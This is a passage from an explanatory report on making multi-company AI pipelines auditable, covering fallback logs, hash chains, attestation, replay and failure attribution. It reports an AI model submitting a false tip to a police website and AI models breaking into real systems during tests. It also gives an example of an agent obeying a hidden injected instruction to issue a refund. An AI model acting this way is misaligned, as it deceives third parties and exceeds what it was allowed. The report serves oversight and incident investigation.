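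The handoff block disappears on later turns. For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends the rest of the conversation straight to the model that took over, provided the later requests also allow fallback. This avoids a refusal on every turn. Since no model declined those later requests, their responses have no handoff block. If a ten-turn conversation fell back on the first turn and stayed there, Opus 4.8 would write all ten answers, but a search for handoff blocks would find only the first. The other nine are still identifiable because the model field names Opus 4.8 and the list of attempts has a fallback entry but none for Fable 5. However, the reason for the switch appears only in the first response.

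A streamed answer arrives piece by piece, and its opening message names the model. If the classifier stops Fable 5 partway through, software that reads the name only from that message will log the wrong model for the rest of the answer. Without streaming, the response omits whatever Fable 5 wrote before it was stopped. The list of attempts still counts those tokens, so the customer's record shows that the text existed but doesn't contain it.

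The stored request may also differ from what the second model, Opus 4.8, received. Opus 4.8 can't read Fable 5's earlier reasoning, so the API removes it from the conversation. In a long session, Opus 4.8 would receive a record of what Fable 5 had done but not the reasoning behind it.

Developers can let Anthropic choose the fallback model by setting the option to "default". The choice depends on the requested model and the category of refusal, and Anthropic does not publish this routing for each model. An auditor can see from each response which model was chosen, but can't look up the rule in force that day or predict which model would have handled a different kind of refusal. An integrator can instead name up to three fallback models and keep that list with the rest of its approved configuration. Calls that a sub-agent makes from inside a tool need their own fallback setting, so reconstructing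 a single answer may require fallback records for several calls.

Logging tools can lose some of this detail. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, stores the requested model, the serving model and the number of fallbacks. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that a later turn sent straight to the fallback model has an empty list of handoffs. It also states that the API does not report the refusal category when a fallback model answers, but Anthropic's example includes it. The two pages may describe different versions of the API. Either way, a platform should store the whole response, not just the fields one tool extracts.

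Without a fallback, a refusal can distort test results. In Inspect, a refused task typically scores zero, which looks the same as a failed attempt unless the tester also checks why the model stopped. A buyer comparing average scores could therefore mistake blocked tasks for poor performance.

### Recording approvals

Traces show how the software handled a request, but not why the company set it up that way. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose assistant recommends a mortgage that its underwriters later find unsuitable. Investigators need to know which model version, prompt template and settings were in use at the time, which customers had access, and who approved all this. In many companies, these facts are spread across test records, configuration files and emails.

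Ojewale and colleagues propose a single chronological record, with entries linked so that later alterations can be detected. Software would add entries for events such as a new prompt template going live. People would add entries when they approve a release, waive a rule or vouch for something such as a licence. Each human decision would be recorded with a named owner, a reason, a scope, any conditions and references to the evidence. An auditor could then check whether a template was approved before its release, and whether the release stayed within the approval's scope and conditions.

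Such a record would have been useful in both episodes in which instructions changed. The May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt would have appeared without a matching approval. Anthropic's changes to Claude Code would have had approvals, and the evidence attached to the first change would have included the test result showing that medium effort was slightly less capable. An auditor could then have asked why the company accepted that loss.

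To show that the idea is practical, Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library that collects events from common training and serving software and lets staff enter approvals from the command line. But they only describe how the method would apply to the bank, and they leave user studies with auditors and developers for future work. They also caution that the order of recorded events does not prove that one caused another.

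Their design fits a single model better than an orchestration layer, and they name systems with several components as a remaining challenge. Every entry has standard fields for the model, the dataset and the deployment, but prompt templates and search settings go into a free-form "details" field, where two companies might describe the same thing differently. For live requests, the library stores a hash of the prompt (a short code calculated from the text) and, optionally, a brief preview. An auditor can use the hash to confirm that a copy of the prompt is genuine, but can't recover a lost prompt from it, so the full text has to be in another log.

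Chaturvedi and colleagues propose a broader framework with four layers. The first covers where models and data came from, the second the application's logic, the third human oversight, and the fourth governance and redress. Traceability applies across all four. They synthesized the framework from earlier research and say that nobody has validated it. They also found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring them.

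Ahn and Kim tested their tracing method on an assistant that writes briefings about Korean companies. For each answer, the trace records what the software did at every step, from identifying the company to the final checks. In 30 fixed test scenarios, every trace was complete, and all 109 expected references led to an approved claim.

A perfect score could mean that the checks pass everything, so the researchers broke one working scenario in seven ways, one at a time. In one version the trace was incomplete, and in another the software had the wrong company. Each of the seven faults set off only the check designed for it. This suggests that a company can automatically detect a gap in its records before an incident makes the missing entry important. The evidence is limited because the researchers chose the faults themselves and tried only one of each kind.

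The tests also did not check whether the approved claims were correct. If the fictional insurer had mistakenly approved last year's policy as a source, every reference would have led to an approved document, but the customer would still have received the wrong deadline.

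## How can the records be trusted and joined across companies?

In the invented claims case, the platform holds nearly all of the evidence, which implicates its own search component. An employee could change one number in the log and shift the blame to Developer B's model. An auditor therefore needs to be able to tell whether anyone has altered the log and to compare it with the other companies' records.

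### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash, the short code calculated from a text, changes if anyone alters the text even slightly. In a hash chain, each log entry carries a code calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's code:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is the contents of entry i, h(i) is its code, and H is the hash function. The open-source library from Ojewale and colleagues uses SHA-256, a standard hash function that produces 256-bit codes, and starts the chain from the fixed word "GENESIS".

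A toy function illustrates the mechanism. It multiplies the previous code by 31, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits as the new code. In this example, the chain starts from 1 and the log has three entries.

| Entry (invented example) | Number | Original code | Code if entry 2 says 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Router's threshold, in hundredths | 50 | 81 | 81 |
| 2. Days allowed in the passage fetched | 30 | 541 | 571 |
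| 3. Number of filters triggered | 0 | 771 | 701 |

The code for entry 2 is 541, the last three digits of 31 × 81 + 30 = 2,541. Suppose an employee changes the 30 to 60, so that the search seems to have found the current policy and the model seems to have misread it. The auditor recalculates the code and gets 571, but the log still has 541. If the employee changes that code to 571 too, entry 3 no longer matches, because 31 × 571 = 17,701 gives 701 and the log has 771. To hide the edit, the employee must recalculate every later code in the log.

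The toy function is easy to fool because many numbers give the same three digits. SHA-256 is designed to make such matches infeasible to find.

### Rebuilt chains and false entries

Anyone who controls the whole log can edit it and recalculate the codes. The edited chain of 81, 571 and 701 is consistent, and only someone who had kept the old final code, 771, could tell that it was not the original. If the employee instead deletes entry 3, the last one, the first two still fit together. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log, but this holds only if the auditor knows the last code or the expected number of entries from another source.

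An outside witness can supply that knowledge. Every hour, the platform could send its latest code to the insurer or a timestamping service, which would add the time and sign both without needing to see any customer's data. Once the witness has signed 771, the platform can't rewrite the earlier entries without creating a mismatch, though it could still rewrite anything logged since the last signature. The platform could also keep two chains and send each witness codes from a different one, so the witnesses would need to compare codes. Ojewale and colleagues suggest outside timestamps to strengthen a log, but their own library relies on the chain alone.

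Witnesses can't help if the log was wrong from the start. If the software fetches last year's policy but records this year's, the chain preserves the false entry. If the software never logs the formatting step, the chain shows no gap, because each entry links to whichever entry came before it. Comparing counts catches some omissions. If the insurer's app sent 1,000 questions in a day and the platform logged 994, six questions are unaccounted for.

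### What secure hardware can sign

Attestation gives an auditor evidence of which software was running, and therefore which software wrote the log. It depends on a trusted execution environment, a region of a processor that even the machine's operating system cannot read or modify. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) applies the technique to the routers that pass requests to model providers. In outline, it works like this:

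1. The platform loads its software into the protected region, and the system calculates a hash of exactly what it loaded.
2. The customer sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
3. The hardware signs the hash and the random number with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of software an auditor has read.

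*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that the result is only as trustworthy as the hardware, the manufacturer's keys and the list of approved software.

That first hash covers the server's software, but the weights and prompts need a further step. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a server with public code and a secret model. The server hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the hash to the signed evidence. An outsider who has read the code has reason to trust that hash without seeing the weights. A separate certificate can then link the same hash to the model's test results. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) also covers the system prompt. In its design, the system hashes the weights once at startup. For each answer, it then signs a statement that ties the output to the model, the inputs and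 the system prompt.

If the hardware had signed a hash of Grok's live system prompt with each reply, anyone could have checked whether the system prompts xAI published were the ones in use by hashing the published version and comparing the two.

The claims assistant would need at least two attestations, because the platform assembles the prompt and Developer B runs the model. The platform would sign a hash of the prompt it sent, Developer B would sign a hash of the prompt it received, and the two hashes would have to match.

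The prototype in *Attestable Audits* (2025) was slow and expensive because it ran a compressed model on ordinary processors. The paper estimated that a version on suitable graphics chips (GPUs) might bring the overhead down to about five times the normal cost. The prototype also required everyone to trust Amazon, which supplied the secure hardware. Repeating the audit on several suppliers' hardware would let each party choose which supplier to trust, but a flaw in any of that hardware could then leak the model.

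Buyers can't easily get attested answers from the large providers yet. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google and Amazon both sell secure hardware, but neither offers attested answers through its main service for calling AI models, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't document anything of the kind. The paper suggests that providers could comply if a regulator required it within two to three years.

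### Proofs that need no special hardware

A provider could instead supply a mathematical proof with each answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system in which the provider first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights, hidden prompts and sampling rules without revealing them. Each proof shows that a computation consistent with that commitment produced the answer. Song wants something stronger than a signed receipt because a receipt is "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

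Proofs are expensive. FlashProve, another 2026 system and the most efficient that Song knew of, took roughly 71 to 93 times as long to prove a computation as a model takes to process the prompt. Song lowers the cost by checking random samples of the work. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, the chance that k random checks all miss it is

(1 − σ)^k.

With σ at 0.5 and 105 checks, that chance is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Song allows for a cheat who makes 2⁶⁴ attempts, which leaves odds of about one in two trillion. The system runs 105 checks on each of three groups of operations, or 315 in all.

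The weakness is the choice of σ. If σ is 0.5, a provider could skip just under half the work, or replace just under half the words, in every answer and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as substituting a smaller model, corrupts far more of the computation. Lowering σ to 0.1 requires 691 checks per group and about 6.6 times as much computation for each proof.

Generating a proof for a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) took 450 seconds of GPU time, even in a lighter setting with 153 checks in all. Commercial models are many times larger. Verifying a proof takes about a hundredth of a second on an ordinary processor. Because proofs take so long to generate, an insurer might want one for a disputed answer, but hardly for every chat.

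### A proven prompt can still be a bad prompt

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* says that attestation "proves code identity, not benignity". If each Grok reply had carried a signed hash of the prompt, the hash would have changed with the first reply after someone edited the prompt in May 2025, and outsiders would have known the time of the edit without relying on xAI. They would not have learned who made the edit, whether anyone had approved it, or what it said. An approval record could show who made the edit and whether anyone had approved it. But even an approved prompt can do harm, as the line about length in Claude Code's prompt did.

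In the claims case, every signature might be valid. The platform ran the software it said it ran, the template was the approved one, and B-Large produced the answer. The customer would still be told that the deadline had passed, because the search had fetched last year's policy. Song explicitly says that the proof does not cover whether outside tools' results are true. Developer B would benefit most, since it could show that it had run the model it sold on the text it received, and the dispute would then be about that text.

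### Four companies, four fragments

To settle that dispute, an auditor would need records from all four companies.

| Company (invented example) | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | The question, the trip dates, the sentence delivered, the correct policy | The prompt and the passage fetched |
| Platform | Nearly the whole trace | Anything Developer B's servers added |
| Integrator | Template versions and their approvals | Any record of this customer |
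| Developer B | The text received, the model's output, the version that ran | The formatting step and the final sentence |

Matching log entries across companies by timestamp is unreliable. If the assistant gets 600 questions an hour and the companies' clocks can differ by up to 30 seconds in either direction, each entry in one log has about ten possible matches in another.

The companies can join their records using a shared request identifier. The insurer's app attaches a random number to the question, and every company copies the number into its own log and passes it on, including in calls to sub-agents. A policy number would also work, but Developer B would learn something about the customer from it.

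The shared number shows which records supposedly belong together, but the auditor still has to check that they agree. Ojewale and colleagues propose signed pointers for companies that won't open their logs to each other. A company publishes a signed reference to an entry in its log, along with a few harmless details such as the model's version and hashes of the relevant files. Developer B could include a hash of the prompt it received. If this hash matches that of the prompt in the platform's log, the two companies agree on the text, and neither has shown it to the other.

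Both companies must hash exactly the same characters, because one extra space changes the hash. If Developer B adds its own system message, it needs one hash from before the addition and another from after.

### Agent identifiers and signed delegation

A request identifier labels one question, but when software acts on other people's systems, those people may also want to know what sent the request and who is responsible for it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the standard early account, considers agent identifiers alongside live monitoring and activity logs. For a request to a website, the identifier could be a line in the request's technical header. It might show only that an AI agent is involved, or it might point to a particular agent and its "agent card", which could list the underlying model, the tools and permissions, and the companies and user behind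 it.

In one example from Chan and colleagues, a regulator hears that an agent is running financial scams. The regulator finds the identifier on the transactions, looks up the agent's card, and asks the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. This works only if the deployer has attached the identifier, and someone who runs an agent on their own machine has little reason to. Chan and colleagues presented their measures as options for further study and did not call for immediate adoption.

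A later proposal from Pustozerova and colleagues also records the chain of delegation behind each task. Signatures would make that chain checkable. The hypothetical insurer could sign a statement that lets the assistant read one policy's trip dates for one hour. The assistant's software could then sign a narrower statement that lets the sub-agent search the policy documents and nothing else. The insurer's database would check the signatures before answering, and an auditor could later see who had authorised each lookup. The signed statements would not show whether the sub-agent had searched sensibly.

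### How long to keep the text

Some harms emerge slowly, such as a hiring agent's bias that might be visible only after hundreds of decisions. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that companies may have to keep logs long after an agent has stopped running. The claims assistant's logs would need little storage. A session whose prompts total 210,000 tokens takes up less than a megabyte, so 100,000 such sessions would fit on a memory stick.

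The stronger objections are about privacy and trade secrets. The insurer's logs would contain hospital letters, the integrator's template and the platform's routing thresholds. Chan and colleagues also warn that as agents do more of people's tasks for them, an agent's log becomes close to a log of the person, which governments or companies could use for surveillance. The researchers would give each reader the least detail the job requires: totals for some purposes, records without names for others, and identifiable records only for a compelling reason.

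But redaction can destroy evidence. In the claims case, 3 March is a detail of a customer's holiday and also the date from which the deadline runs. A platform that blanked out all dates could no longer show whether the model had calculated the deadline correctly. Moving every date in the record by the same number of days would hide the real dates and still allow the calculation to be checked, as long as the platform separately recorded which policy applied.

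A company can delete a text without breaking a hash chain if the chain contains only a hash of the text. The software should add a random value to the text before hashing it, because otherwise anyone with the hash could recover a short text, such as a policy number, by trying every possibility. The company then deletes the random value along with the text.

Model developers often delete their copies quickly. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties and preventing harm. Approved customers can have their content excluded from these logs under a zero-retention arrangement. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) confirmed that the arrangement covers its most advanced models. It acknowledged that some serious risks may be visible only across several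 interactions, and previewed a system to detect them without keeping the content. OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

Anthropic, by contrast, has required at least 30 days' retention by default for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 since 9 June 2026, on every platform that offers them. On Amazon's Bedrock service, AWS blocks requests to Fable 5 unless the customer has agreed to share data with the provider. In September, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Anthropic was backing away from the rule after business customers complained. The headline was premature, because the rule's replacement was to bring zero-retention protections only "eventually". Anthropic's *API and data retention*, which covers models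 as recent as Fable 5.2, still requires the 30 days unless the company expressly authorises an exception.

These terms limit what an auditor can check. Suppose the customer with the damaged suitcase complains on 1 June, 48 days after the answer. If Developer B deletes its copy after 30 days, or never kept one, the platform's log is the only record of the prompt. A signed pointer from 14 April would still let an auditor check that log, because the pointer contains a hash and not the customer's words. A zero-retention contract could require the developer to return such a pointer with every answer and the customer to store it.

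### The false tip in Philadelphia

Good records are of little use until somebody reads them. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information and falsely claimed to recall seeing someone near the scene who matched the description. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's job was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages.

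The model's instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic acknowledging that they did not ban submitting forms. Whoever wrote them was probably thinking of shops and user accounts.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police then found it in their own records, where it had gone to spam without reaching an investigator. Both organisations had therefore held a record of the event throughout that time. An agent identifier on the form might have alerted the police sooner, if their website had checked for one. The department called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes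 this and similar cases as having minimal real-world impact. That seems fair for this tip, which nobody acted on because it went to spam.

The volume of logs partly explains such delays. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search, earlier in 2026, of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January.

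Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. At a minute each, one person would have needed more than 75 years of full-time work to review them, so Anthropic used Claude. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model may overlook the same things in a transcript that an earlier version overlooked when acting.

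The Philadelphia transcript came from Anthropic's own testing, so the retention terms for Anthropic's customers did not apply. Under a 30-day limit, the transcript would have been deleted on 17 August, six weeks before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip.

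## Can the cause of an output be found from the records?

The transcript of the false tip in Philadelphia shows what Claude Haiku 4.5 typed and which instructions it had. It can't show whether the model would still have submitted the form if those instructions had banned submitting forms, because nobody ran that version. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that someone who only reads a finished transcript cannot tell a cause of failure from something that happened alongside it. To find out, an investigator has to change something and run the case again, which requires a reliable way to rerun it.

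### Why the same prompt gives different answers

The simplest replay resends a stored prompt, unchanged, to the same model. The answer will often differ because the software picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which should produce the same answer every time, but commercial services often return different answers even at that setting.

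Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why the same request can produce different outputs. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of a sum can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 does the same. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and it may order its sums differently for batches of different sizes. One customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at the time.

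The lab asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that the number and version of the graphics chips also affect the output. Reasoning models are affected most, because a tiny difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

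Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42.

The slowdown from making results reproducible has since shrunk. In January, *LLM-42* (2026) reported that a single request needing identical results could slow its whole batch, cutting throughput by 56%, and suggested that this was why companies mostly reserved deterministic modes for debugging. In November, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reported delays of only 4 to 17% on two open models, while the deterministic modes built into the same serving software took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal. Variation can also come from outside the arithmetic. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the scheduler and cache decide what each routine receives,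 so they have to behave consistently too.

A host could now reasonably offer exact replay for disputed answers. The hypothetical insurer could not add it on its own, because Developer B would have to run the original request in a mode that allows exact replay and keep the same hardware and software for the rerun. An exact match would be good evidence that the stored prompt and settings were complete, but it would not explain why the model gave that answer.

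### Replaying an agent

An agent also reads files, calls tools and changes things. If an investigator reruns the claims assistant in June, the insurer may have removed last year's policy from the document store. The software can return the recorded search result instead of searching again. But if a change to the prompt leads the model to call a tool it did not call on 14 April, there is no recorded result to return. The investigator then needs a copy of the whole environment that cannot send real emails or pay real claims.

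Coding agents are easier to rerun because they work inside a container that researchers can rebuild. Even so, *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports an exact replay for only 70 of 94 recorded runs. Most of the others printed values that change each time, such as random tokens. The researchers dropped the runs that did not replay exactly, because continuing from a different state would have tested a different history.

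Runs restored from the same saved state can also agree with one another and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored a simulated environment at 24 points, using tools that failed at random and a fixed script in place of a model. The restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. Yet five copies of each saved state always agreed with one another. The saved state had omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers, so every copy had the same error. Once the researchers saved that position too, all the differences disappeared.

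An investigator should therefore compare a replay with the original run and report how often they match. Comparing only the final results isn't enough, because the final grade in this experiment was the same every time.

### When the model is gone

Suppose Developer B retires the February version of B-Large in December, and a customer sues in January. The trace from 14 April still contains the prompt, the outdated passage and the answer, so anyone can check the model's arithmetic. But without the old model, nobody can find out what it would have written if the search had fetched the current policy, or how often it misread policies in general. Testing its successor wouldn't answer either question, because the two versions may behave differently.

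If Developer B has kept the weights, a court or regulator could ask for access, but an exact replay would also need the old serving software and similar chips. A platform that runs an open model can keep its own copy. Everyone else has to run the important tests and store the results before the developer retires the model, so they have to guess which answers people will later dispute.

### Changing one part and running again

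In a counterfactual replay, the investigator changes one part of a request, keeps the rest, and reruns it many times, because a single answer could differ by chance. The investigator must also rerun the unchanged request as many times for comparison.

In the case of the damaged suitcase, an auditor can test whether last year's policy passage caused the error by replacing it with this year's and rerunning the request. Suppose 97 of 100 reruns with the old passage produce the false statement that the deadline has passed, compared with 2 of 100 with the new one. The old passage would then account for nearly all of the errors. If the figures were 97 and 95, the auditor would have to look for another cause, even if the old passage looked suspicious in the log.

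The label showing where a text came from can affect a model's response as much as the text's content. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, researchers put the same wrong claims, word for word, in the model's own thoughts or in messages from a user, a tool or memory. Changing the placement changed how often models openly corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. An orchestration layer chooses these labels every time it assembles a prompt.

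With an agent, the investigator also has to decide at which step to intervene. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The log shows the harm at the refund step, but the agent had already decided to pay. Shah's software keeps everything before a chosen step unchanged and reruns the agent from that step many times.

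Redoing an early step means redoing every later step as well, which complicates finding the cause. Suppose the agent issues a refund in 60% of runs when it makes the decision again. Redoing the harmless order lookup lowers the refund rate from 100% to 60%, but only because the agent then decides again. Redoing the decision also lowers the rate to 60%, while redoing the confirmation leaves it at 100%. Shah therefore picks the latest step that still makes a clear difference when redone, which here is the decision.

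The method found the right step in artificial cases that Shah had built with a known answer. Shah did not test it on real tools with lasting side effects. Its rule might also miss an early mistake that the agent could still have corrected later.

### When two changes interact

Suppose that in June the hypothetical integrator rewrites its template for medical claims. In the same week, the platform starts sending those questions to B-Large instead of A-Large. The share of answers with wrong deadlines rises from 2% to 30%, and each company blames the other's change. An investigator reruns the same set of test questions with all four combinations of template (old or new) and model (A-Large or B-Large).

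| Wrong deadlines (invented example) | A-Large | B-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Old template | 2% | 4% |
| New template | 3% | 30% |

The new template alone adds 1 point and the new model alone adds 2, but together they add 28. The remaining 25 points (28 − 1 − 2) are interaction, meaning harm that occurs only when both changes are present. One possible explanation is a new line in the template, "Use the first time limit in the passage." The passage gives the baggage limit first. A-Large usually looks for the medical limit despite the new line, while B-Large follows the line and uses the baggage limit.

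The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, assigns each change its average effect across all possible orders of the changes.

| Order (invented example) | Added by the template | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Template first | 3 − 2 = 1 | 30 − 3 = 27 |
| Model first | 30 − 4 = 26 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Average | 13.5 | 14.5 |

The averages add up to the full 28 points. Undoing each change separately gives a total of 53, because restoring the old template removes 26 points and restoring the old model removes 27. Shah tested both methods on an artificial failure that required two steps to go wrong together. The Shapley method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step roughly zero, for a total of 0.909 against a true value of 0.91. Testing one step at a time overcounted. Anthropic's removal of single lines from Claude Code's prompt has the same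 limitation, since it shows each line's effect only when all the other lines are present.

The investigator can detect a large interaction with few reruns. With 100 test questions per combination, the margin of error on the 25 points is about 11 points either way. Small effects are much harder to measure, and even 1,000 questions per combination would not reliably distinguish the 2% from the 3%.

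The number of combinations also doubles with each added change. Two changes produce four combinations, but ten produce 1,024, so Shah's software samples a limited number of orders.

### Why a share of the cause is not a share of the blame

The figures 13.5 and 14.5 measure only how much each change contributed to the rise, so their closeness doesn't mean that the integrator and the platform are about equally at fault. The figures would be the same whether the platform had announced the new model three months ahead and asked its customers to test it, or had switched overnight without telling anyone. Reruns can't settle the moral and legal questions of who knew, who could have tested the combination and who had promised to do so.

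The shares also depend on what the investigator counts as one change. Suppose the interaction also requires a lower reasoning effort, which the platform set when it switched models. If the investigator counts the model and the effort setting as separate changes, the template, the model and the setting each get a third of the interaction. The platform made two of these three changes, so its share of the interaction rises from half to two-thirds, although the event is the same.

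The shares also don't show how to repair the system. If the two changes had worked independently, one adding 13.5 points and the other 14.5, the Shapley values would be the same as in the actual example, but restoring the old template would leave 16.5% of answers wrong. In the actual example it leaves 4%, so either company could fix most of the problem alone. An investigator should report all four failure rates, not only the Shapley values.

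Finally, the rates describe a large group of answers. If the two changes never turned a wrong answer into a right one, they account for 28 of every 30 wrong deadlines, and the other two would have been wrong anyway. Finding out whether the changes caused a particular customer's wrong deadline requires rerunning that customer's request several times, and even then the result is only a probability.

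### Finding the failing step in a long log

Reruns cost money and need a working copy of the system, so many researchers have instead asked a model to read the log and identify what caused the failure. The standard test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The model reading the log, called the judge, must name the responsible agent and the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. According to Shah, the best early accuracy in identifying the exact step was only about 14%.

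MAST, also from 2025, sorts failures into 14 types derived from 150 recorded runs. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes a collection of more than 1,600. Poor coordination and poor system design did as much harm as mistakes by individual models. Such labels are useful for deciding what to improve in general, but they don't establish the cause of a given failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that the MAST study found failures to verify work were also common in runs that succeeded.

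*VERSE* (2026) tested diagnoses by rerunning recorded traces and found that reading a trace identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the step where the failure occurred.

The table gives some of the best results from 2026. In the Who&When and Who&When Pro rows, the judge is the same model, GLM-5.2, so the gain comes from the method.

| Benchmark and method | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
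|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, whole log read at once | 184 | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Who&When, method of Deng and colleagues | 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant, outputs only | 220 | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, inputs and outputs | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, with reruns as well | 220 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When Pro, whole log read at once | 300 | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Who&When Pro, method of Deng and colleagues | 300 | 85.4% | 80.3% |

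In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the judge first maps which steps used information from which earlier steps, then traces suspicious steps backwards and forwards. In one run, one agent fetched a table of films, a second compared two rankings, and the final answer gave five shared films instead of six. The table was correct, but the second agent had left out *Demon Slayer*. The map led the judge to that comparison rather than to the final answer, where the error became visible.

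*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) goes further and checks whether each agent correctly used what it received. On 1,228 failed runs, this beat reading the whole log at once by 2.2 to 11.1 points. Knowing only which steps were connected gave mixed results. When several companies are in the chain, these checks let an auditor distinguish an agent that introduced an error from one that passed it on. *AgenTracer* instead trains a small model on the results of counterfactual replays. The model beat much larger general models on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

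Better methods have helped a great deal, but a judge that identifies the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases is not reliable enough to determine who should pay.

Better records also help. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built TraceElephant because Who&When's logs contain what agents wrote but not what they received. They judged that these missing inputs kept developers from reliably finding the cause in at least 21% of Who&When's cases. Adding the inputs and the system's configuration raised step accuracy from 17% to about 30%, which is direct evidence for storing rendered prompts. The judges in those tests had the correct answer to the task. Without it, step accuracy with the fuller records fell from 30.3% to 26.1%.

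### Doubts about the answer key

An accuracy score also depends on how the benchmark defines the right answer. Suppose the claims assistant's sub-agent misquotes a limit and a later checking step misses the mistake. Under Who&When's definition, the decisive error is the misquotation. TraceElephant's annotators would choose the checking step, because its job was to catch such errors. Both choices are reasonable, but the second relies on a judgment about responsibility, even though the label looks factual. Even with shared rules, the annotators' initial agreement on which step to choose was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers a benchmark that allows for several perspectives on the same failure.

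*Who&When Pro* avoids much of this by replaying the start of a successful run, injecting one error and letting the run continue, which produced 12,326 failures with a known origin. But the injection leaves traces. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that looks at one step at a time and so cannot compare steps. It found the error from the reasoning text alone in all 311 runs of one system and in 95.2% of runs of another.

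In 310 of those 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the error. Models trained on these labels scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. General models without this training lost at most 9 points, so they relied little on where the reasoning stopped. The high scores in the table may therefore reflect real diagnosis, but of errors easier to spot than natural ones.

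Many natural failures may have no decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found a decisive step, verified by replay, in only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Across benchmarks, the share ranged from 0% to 87.4%. Where few failures have a decisive step, annotators tend to mark the place where the agent gave up, and a rule that always names the last step scores very well.

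*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests diagnoses of agent failures without an answer key. The agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where one task is to calculate a customer's compensation from files that contain both the current policy and an outdated one. After a failure, a second model picks a step and supplies one replacement action. Five times, the software restores the state before that step, makes the replacement and lets the original agent finish. The score is the success rate of these runs minus the success rate when the software repeats the original action, which corrects for recoveries that happen by chance.

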